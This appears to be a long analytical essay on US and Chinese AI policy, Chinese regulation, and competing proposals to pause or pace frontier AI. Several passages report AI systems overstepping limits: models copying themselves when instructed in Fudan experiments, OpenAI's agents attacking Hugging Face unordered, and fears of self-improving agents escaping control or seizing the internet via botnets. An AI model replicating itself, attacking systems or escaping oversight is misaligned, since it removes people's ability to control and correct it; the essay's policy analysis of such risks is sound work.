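Some prominent Chinese scientists share the worry behind the American calls. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, joined other Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in calling for "red lines" on AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This resembles the limits on AI research by AI that Americans proposed in 2026.

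Chinese institutes have also worked on the risk of losing control of AI. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that they had given two open-weight models tools and told them to copy themselves. One model succeeded in half of its trials and the other in nine-tenths. In September 2024, a national standards committee had published a safety framework that listed the possibility of AI acquiring resources, replicating itself and trying to take control from people. The framework is non-binding guidance, but it shows that the idea of losing control had appeared in official documents almost two years before Xi mentioned it in public.

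These people have access to the government, and their views make it hard to argue that only Westerners care about the problem. But they don't decide policy. Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk points out that almost everyone with enough technical knowledge to brief the government on AI also has a stake in the race, which may lead them to play down the danger. The developers she met did not seem to share Yao's urgency.

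### What Chinese law requires before release

China regulated generative AI earlier than the United States. Since August 2023, companies that offer it to the public in China have had to follow rules issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies. The rules require lawful training data and ban, among other things, content that undermines state power or national unity. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government.

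The assessment is mainly for catching violations of "core socialist values" and discrimination, which make up 17 of the 31 risks listed in a 2024 technical document. Most of the others concern business misconduct, people's legal rights and inaccurate answers. The company compiles at least 2,000 test questions and samples at least 1,000 of them, and the model should answer at least 90 percent acceptably. It must also refuse almost all of a separate set of forbidden questions.

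A model could pass these tests and still be very good at hacking, since the 31 risks don't include any measure of capability. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk doubted that regulators would catch a model like Mythos, and he took the release of Kimi K3 without visible fuss as further evidence. Even if Zhang is right that regulators learn of such abilities through informal contact, outsiders can't tell whether they have ever asked a company to hold back a model. Hajdari adds that the reviews don't cover changes developers make after release.

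China also has binding rules for human-like AI, meaning chatbots that imitate a personality and build emotional relationships with their users. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have made providers remind users to take a break after two hours, watch for signs of dependence, and have a person take over when a user talked about suicide. It would also have required a security assessment before a service introduced human-like features. These rules could reduce harm to users, but they do not limit how powerful a model a laboratory can train.

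Chinese rules therefore restrict models' public output much more than their capabilities. Content reviews sometimes delay releases, and training a model to avoid forbidden subjects takes some staff and compute. But the 2023 rules exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company can train a larger model, or use one internally, without approval. In the terms of the American debate, these are safety rules and don't limit the pace of development.

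Still, they matter to whether China could slow down. Beijing already has a regulator that can keep a model off the Chinese market, and companies that expect to obey it. Beijing could therefore add a test for hacking or self-improvement more quickly than Congress could pass a law. Schaefer expects tougher testing of capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Limiting training would require new rules and a way to monitor data centres, but Chinese laboratories are in a weak position to resist if the party decides to do it.

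### Keeping the best models at home

In early July, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering restrictions on foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models. ChinaTalk quotes the report as saying that future models might be "barred from public release or restricted to domestic use". Ten days later, Xi praised open source in Shanghai. Schaefer took the speech to mean that China wasn't ready to abandon open models yet, partly because their popularity could make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

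The motive for any restriction is uncertain. Arcesati can't tell whether officials fear what powerful models might do or simply want to stop valuable know-how from leaving China. Schneider thinks the security services would have the stronger case inside the government. Open models bring China goodwill and customers, but these benefits are spread widely, while the security services would have to deal directly with hackers and dissidents who had better tools.

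ChinaTalk estimated how China would handle its first model as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos. It considered an ordinary release, gradual access starting with ministries and trusted companies, and exclusive use by the state.

| Writer | Ordinary release | Gradual access | Kept by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |

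Zhang disagreed with the others and gave the last outcome 45 percent, more than any alternative. People could freely download GLM-5.3 when it appeared, although Anthropic put its hacking skills close to those of Mythos. Schneider and Ottinger had thought this outcome less likely than gradual access. It suggests that even in autumn 2026 Beijing was not holding back Chinese models for safety reasons, although GLM-5.3 may not have been quite capable enough to alarm the regulator.

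If Beijing does restrict access, a Chinese laboratory could keep its weights secret and continue training at full speed, so American officials should not mistake the restriction for a slowdown. American developers would have less to learn from Chinese models, and foreigners could no longer test the best of them. Estimates of the American lead would therefore be less reliable, which could make Washington more reluctant to restrain its own companies.

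### Superintelligence or wide use

Many specialists on China think its government wants cheap, reliable AI throughout the economy and treats AI much as it treated the internet. American arguments about a race usually assume that China, like the United States, wants a system so capable that whoever builds it first gains a decisive advantage. Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

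Official documents support this reading. The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference, printed as Beijing Review's *Full text* (2026), calls for innovation led by companies and driven by the market. It also calls for AI in schools, farms, hospitals, transport and government offices, and for a new "token economy" built on language models. The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets measure adoption, so a government could meet them with models well behind the American frontier.

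Zakaria thinks this explains why Xi could ask for AI to be both open and safe without seeing a contradiction, just as a government can encourage everyone to connect to the internet and also ask for good cybersecurity. Schneider makes a similar point about chips. Beijing has discouraged purchases of the American chips it is allowed to buy, which makes sense if it has many years to build its own industry. A leadership that expected the contest to end in 2028 would probably take every chip it could get. The policy is fairly strong evidence that Beijing expects a longer contest, because it means giving up useful chips now, though fear of depending on a rival or of hidden flaws in American chips could also explain it.

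The case that China is racing for superintelligence relies more on what its companies say and build. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has called AGI the company's destination. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and that the final goal was superintelligence. Companies say such things to attract investors and staff. But Chinese laboratories have also built models within months of the frontier despite a shortage of chips, and they would hardly have needed to if they only wanted AI for schools and farms.

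The government might also be racing in secret. Zhang recalls that China hid its early work on nuclear weapons and satellites, and built industries in remote regions to hide them from the Americans and Soviets. An AI project would be easier to conceal, because outsiders don't know which chips are inside Chinese data centres or how heavily the owners use them. In an October 2025 guide, the CAC told government agencies not to put secrets into AI models that aren't cleared to handle them, which implies that some models are cleared. But these might be ordinary models running on secure computers.

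A Chinese AI project would be hard to keep secret, mainly because the country has a limited number of leading AI researchers, they know one another, and many have worked abroad. If several of them stopped publishing, their colleagues would notice. The project would also have to take scarce chips from companies whose products the government wants used everywhere. A secret project remains possible, but there is no public evidence of a Chinese state project on the scale of the leading American laboratories.

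The Chinese government's main aim seems to be wide use of AI, though some of the companies it supports are aiming for superintelligence. A government that sees AI as a normal technology has no strong wish to reach superintelligence first, but it also has little reason to stop its companies from pursuing it. It would have less to lose from a shared limit on the most capable models, as long as existing AI could stay in use, but it would first have to believe that those models were dangerous enough to justify the limit.

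Beijing could change its mind quickly. Schneider suggests that Xi's speech may have marked a high point for openness, and that a serious attack using a Chinese model could frighten Beijing as Mythos frightened the White House. Ottinger disagrees, at least about hacking. She says that China has collected software flaws for years and that its government doesn't see more of them as a threat at home. An AI system that escaped a Chinese company's control would be a better test of what Beijing fears, because the party could not treat it as a familiar kind of crime.

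### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November Xi and President Biden met in Lima, where the White House said they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. This remains the clearest overlap between the two sides' accounts of what they have agreed on AI. The point was easy to accept, because neither government was known to want AI to control its nuclear weapons.

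In 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. AI guardrails came up in May. In September, they agreed to set up an alert system for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times, although Trump remained reluctant to add guardrails. Bessent expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance a regular dialogue that would also cover testing methods.

An alert channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model attacked Chinese computers in the way OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. The US-Soviet hotline of 1963 had a similar purpose, and it didn't require either side to build fewer weapons. Shared testing methods could do more to encourage restraint in the long run. Game theory suggests that a joint halt needs both sides to see the danger, and they are more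 likely to agree about a risk they have measured in the same way.

Bessent said on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen the day before that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

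The Chinese account was more general. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi asked Trump for joint efforts to address the security risks of AI and keep it "under human control". That sentence does not mention military decisions. It closely resembles what Xi had already said in Shanghai, and he could have said it without agreeing to anything new. The specific military promise therefore depends on Bessent's account, whereas both governments put the nuclear promise in writing in 2024.

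Bessent's wording also leaves room for disagreement. If humans must take part in "any" military decision, a drone could not choose a target by itself, but if the rule covers only major operations, a commander could approve an attack and let drones choose every target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

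Both countries may also be tempted to cheat, because a force that waits for a person to approve each step may lose to one that doesn't. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. The United States has similar ambitions, and in September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Liao worries that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will accept whatever the machine recommends, leaving humans involved only in name.

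Trump gave a broader account than Bessent. Frudd reported that he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He added that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". At the summit, he had opposed international regulation of AI. These remarks could all be consistent if he meant rules that would cost neither country much, but such rules would hardly slow either country down. Bessent told CNBC that the United States must stay ahead, and that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition.

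By the end of November 2026, there were no reports that either government had committed to slowing frontier development, alone or with the other. Trump and Xi's next chance to discuss it was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where diplomats expected them to meet for the fourth time that year.

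## How pause proposals deal with China

Neither the US nor China has agreed to slow frontier AI development, but campaigners, researchers and company heads have proposed terms for doing so since 2023. Some proposals don't mention China. Others would take effect only after Beijing agreed, and a few would start in the United States alone and slow development only as much as the US lead over China allowed.

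### Calls for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose it if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading laboratory stopped. China had no model as good as GPT-4 at the time, so Chinese laboratories could have accepted the letter's terms and spent the six months catching up.

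The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for an open-ended ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Andrew Yao, the Tsinghua computer scientist who had joined the call for red lines in Beijing the year before. The idea has some support among senior Chinese scientists, but only governments can impose a ban, and the statement does not specify which government should act first.

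PauseAI, a campaign group that began in 2023, wants a treaty to create an international agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy. The agency would stop the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers knew how to make them safe. China would have to sign too, so Bessent's objection doesn't apply to the group's main demand. PauseAI expects China to want a treaty that guarantees other countries will stop. A government that was very afraid of losing control of AI would want one, but Beijing hasn't shown that much fear.

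In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most detailed plan, a draft international agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitored those above 10²². The ban's threshold is about a twentieth of outside estimates of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Governments would also monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At 40 percent efficiency, 16 of these chips would take about five years to reach the ban's threshold, so smaller clusters would pose little danger until algorithms improved a great deal.

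The draft would also ban research that led towards superintelligence or made cheating harder to detect, and members would withhold chips from countries outside the coalition. Its drafters concede that the agreement would give up the American lead, put sensitive information at risk during inspections, and cost companies and investors money, but they think racing is worse. Of the four premises behind the objection about China, they reject the last, that losing the lead is worse than the danger that restraint would avert.

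Senator Bernie Sanders has called for Trump and Xi to agree on a pause. In September 2026 he was also drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for anyone working on it, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. A pause by both countries would answer the objection about China, but the bill on its own would be the strictest form of unilateral restraint.

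### Calls to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic's position was that it would slow down if all its rivals did the same. In July, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort. Amodei echoed their title in September, but he didn't want the US to wait for China before showing restraint.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators much the same access as employees. With help from their governments, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, the democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. The steps need not come in that order, and Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

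On November 30 he added principles for an American law. A few hours later OpenAI answered with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The table compares the terms of six proposals.

| Proposal | When it starts | How long it lasts | Who checks | If China refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | At once | At least six months | Nobody named | No answer |
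| *Statement on Superintelligence* | At once | Until scientists and the public accept the technology | Nobody named | No answer |
| PauseAI | When countries sign a treaty | Until developers can make AI safe | An international agency | No treaty, so no general pause |
| Draft agreement | When the United States and China agree | Until superintelligence can be built safely | Governments, by tracking chips and inspecting sites | No agreement |
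| Amodei | When Congress passes a law | 60 to 90 days for each much stronger model | Public agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside companies | The United States slows anyway, within its lead |
| OpenAI | When laboratories agree | Limits rise as safety and human abilities improve | Nobody named | No answer |

Only Amodei's proposal gives the United States a course of action if China refuses. It is also the mildest of the six, with the possible exception of OpenAI's, whose severity depends on where laboratories set the limit.

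### Amodei's plan for staying ahead

Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Trying to make that year's models safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

Two events in 2026 changed Amodei's mind about the speed of AI development: AI began to accelerate the work of building its successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In November the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to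 put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

But he also agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He expects Chinese projects to take risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he says, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. He therefore suggests that export controls and better security would extend the democracies' lead, and that democracies could give up some of that lead to move more slowly.

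To increase the lead, Amodei wants the United States and its allies to stop selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and to end smuggling, remote rental, unauthorised distillation and the theft of model weights. In November he backed three export-control bills, which Zvi lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei expects these measures to widen the US lead over three to five years, but the danger he describes could arrive within one. The United States would therefore have to use up much of its lead before the new controls had added to it.

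The controls are also hard to apply because China can respond by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need. American data centres also rely on Chinese components, says Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The November rule on renting chips abroad shows that the US government will accept some of this risk, but it may have to choose between a trade truce and a wider lead over China.

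Amodei leaves room for agreements with China. According to Kumari, he describes several levels of agreement, starting with bans on certain dangerous uses of AI, then tests for acute risks, a global standards body, and possibly a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. He considers a broad limit on the pace of development much harder, because a country could gain so much by cheating. He thinks any deal needs strong verification, or must be narrow enough that cheating wouldn't bring a decisive military advantage.

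### The waiting period

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, builds his proposed law on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Public agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and the government can block a dangerous one.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies.
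4. A waiting period prevents AI from improving itself without human control.
5. The pace of frontier development depends on progress in safety.

The tests in the second principle would cover biology, cyber attack, loss of control and national security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). For the fifth principle, NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes possible checkpoints, where a model that reaches a set level of ability can advance only with evidence that it is safe. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, whereas Trump wants a single federal standard. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

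The waiting period of 60 to 90 days is the most specific limit on speed. A qualified agency could lengthen it, and research would continue with the older model in the meantime. If a new model makes research *r* times as fast, a wait of *W* days costs

*W*(1 − 1/*r*)

days of progress at the new speed. A 90-day wait costs 18 days if the new model speeds research up by a quarter, 45 days if it doubles the speed and 60 days if it triples it. The rule therefore costs little while AI contributes little to research, and most when self-improvement is fastest. That suits its purpose, but it also means that the United States would spend most of its lead when the lead might be worth most.

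Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, even small ones. If China lost no time, a 6.5-month lead would shrink to about 4.5 months at the first milestone and to between 1.5 and 3 months at the second. On these figures, some of the lead would remain after the wait, and more would remain if, as ChinaTalk expects, a slower leader also slows its followers. A much longer wait might eliminate the lead. A law that followed Amodei's own reasoning would let the agency shorten the wait as well as lengthen it, depending on how close China was.

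If the rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. An agency would also need an agreed way to measure capabilities. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

### OpenAI's limit

OpenAI proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance on average, its perplexity is 8, and better predictors have lower perplexity. Laboratories would use perplexity and other tests to set a series of thresholds, and would pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what the models do, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI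 Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Perplexity has weaknesses as the basis for an agreement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning accounts for much of the recent progress, so a model could stay within the limit and still become much more capable. OpenAI also calculates its own figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. They could check many Chinese models more easily, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it.

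OpenAI's proposal relies on an agreement among companies and gives governments no specific role. American companies that agreed to limit their products could violate competition law, which is why Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions. A Chinese company could hardly sign without Beijing's approval. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards. That is a good argument for common rules, but if nobody enforced them, OpenAI would still struggle to know whether its rivals were following them.

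### The objection that pacing is too little

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but considers the plan far too weak. Amodei writes that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and he seems to think a domestic slowdown could achieve this. Lifland thinks it would probably take an agreement with China. Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's postponed training run will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. If Anthropic kept to its own 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the first of the two milestones by about two weeks and the second by about four.

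Amodei and Lifland also disagree about method. Amodei would block models that reach a certain level of ability without matching progress on safety. Lifland prefers a cap on research compute, which doesn't require anyone to judge how safe a model is but would use up more of the lead over China.

Zvi doubts that the first three principles would constrain companies much. Laboratories already test their models, and a company could write a risk report that met the law but revealed little. He says Anthropic itself has prepared one framework to satisfy California's law and kept another for its own use. He would also like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country.

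It is unclear how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause depends on China. In January he said he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. A binding agreement with China would remove only the first reason. If the other two are enough alone, Amodei would reject even a mutual pause.

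The Toda Peace Institute, which works on conflict and disarmament, objects to the order of the steps. Its paper *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a danger on this scale needs rules that cover more than one group of allies. It proposes a UN process on verification, a leading role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attack, and a body with the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would have more legitimacy than an American agency, but it could restrict American or Chinese systems only if those two governments let it, so they would still have to agree first.

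### The objection that pacing helps China or the incumbents

In *The AI danger that matters most?*, the columnist Thiessen (2026) argues that losing the AI race with China would be worse than falling behind in the Cold War. If the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could build more. But Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, as saying that a country that fell behind in self-improving AI might never catch up. If he is right, a delay of a few months could have permanent consequences.

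However, the same assumption strengthens the case for caution, because AI that improves itself too fast for any rival to catch up would also leave its makers little time to notice and correct a fault. Thiessen's argument also depends on China being close enough to take the lead during the delay. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, says that the prediction of a Chinese victory is based on a misreading of Beijing's capabilities.

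Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop alone, but complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without explaining it. He argues that a better model doesn't produce drones unless someone also finds the minerals, builds the factories and trains the troops, and that the United States and China may each lead in different parts of that work. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey Beijing. This criticism is a little unfair, since Amodei mentions both possibilities. More seriously, Bauschard adds Taiwan to the targets that Chinese leaders might attack if they feared an overwhelming American lead. A plan to make the lead "as large as possible" would increase that risk.

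Other critics think the plan favours the companies that already lead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that only laboratories with many lawyers could meet such rules, and that those laboratories would end up writing them. He also says that Amodei has no answer to officials who misuse their power to block a model, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Audits and risk reports could burden a newcomer to the frontier more than Anthropic, but the waiting period might burden the leader most. If it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, the leader would have to wait while companies just behind it did not, and Chinese companies would not have to wait at all.

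In China, *Global Times* described the September essay as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This suspicion contradicts the fear that pacing would hand China the lead, but each side can believe the version that makes it look like the victim.

### Whether conditional pledges lead anywhere

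In June the blog Tech Trenches mocked Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival did, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The blog repeats the remark in *Same Song, New Ticker*. The point is fair, because a company that is sure its rivals will refuse can promise anything without having to follow through, so its promise is no evidence of what it wants.

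The chance that everyone agrees also falls quickly as the number of parties grows. If each rival has an 80 percent chance of accepting and decides independently, the chance that all accept is 64 percent with two rivals, 33 percent with five, and 11 percent with ten.

Many treaties are conditional pledges too, and their conditions have strongly affected whether they took effect. The Montreal Protocol took effect once 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting gases had ratified it, which took less than two years. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, needs ratification by all 44 countries on a list. Nine of them, including the United States and China, have either not ratified it or withdrawn their ratification, and after 30 years it is still not in force. Even so, the treaty's organisation built a worldwide network that detects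 nuclear tests, and nearly every country has stopped testing.

A conditional pledge can be useful before its condition is met, if those who make it prepare for that day. Anthropic's pledge would mean more if the company named the rivals, specified what each had to do and how to check it, and required agreement only from those with most of the world's compute. The pledge would also be more believable if Anthropic accepted some of the burden in advance, for example by admitting inspectors or helping to develop verification tools. The company has gone some way towards this by admitting evaluators and adopting a short waiting period of its own, but not in a form that Beijing could check.

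Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the company Gladstone AI and have advised the US government on AI risk, expect preparation to matter most after a disaster. They think a treaty has no chance because it would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, they imagine an AI attack that cuts off power to 93 million Americans for a month and kills two million. They expect that Trump would then negotiate with Xi directly, but would have no reliable way to check that China had paused. The Senate is probably a smaller obstacle than verification, because presidents can make agreements without it, as Bush did with the nuclear cuts of 1991. If the Harrises are right about the timing, governments would have to work on verification before a disaster to have it ready for the negotiations.

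The US government has not offered to pause even on the condition that China does too, and Trump has said he doesn't want to work with Xi on regulating AI. The administration would lose nothing by making that offer if Bessent is right about China, and it would find out if he is wrong.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls usually find that Americans prefer slower and safer AI, but the size of the majority depends on the alternative.

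| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | American adults | For or against a six-month pause on some AI development | 58–61% for, 19–23% against |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 American adults | The same, in more neutral words | 51% for, 25% against |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | American voters | A careful, controlled approach, or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose care |
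| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | The same voters | Using America's advantage to stop any country building powerful AI, or building it fast to outpace China | 50% for the first, 23% for the second |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it fast even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
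| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether and how to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until proven safe, or never; 5% wanted fast development |

The two April 2023 polls asked about the same pause, but their results differ by 7 to 10 points. The two June 2024 questions went to the same respondents. Three-quarters chose a careful approach over being first, but only half chose to stop every country, including their own, from building powerful AI. The second question named China, and there was still no majority for racing. But it also proposed a much stronger policy, so the difference between the two results doesn't show the effect of mentioning China.

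Two of the poll sponsors want tighter limits on AI and may have chosen wording that helps their cause. The Gallup poll is harder to dismiss as biased in this way, because Gallup's partner exists to strengthen American competitiveness in technology. But about eight in ten of its respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many of them evidently want both safety rules and an American lead.

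None of these questions required people to choose between the two. Respondents could favour slower development because they believed that the United States would stay ahead, or that China would slow down too. Pollsters could test this better by asking half the sample whether the United States should slow down if China agreed to do the same, and the other half whether it should slow down even if China did not. Comparing the answers would show how much of the support is for unilateral restraint. All these polls predate the attack on Hugging Face and the arguments of autumn 2026, so opinion may have shifted.
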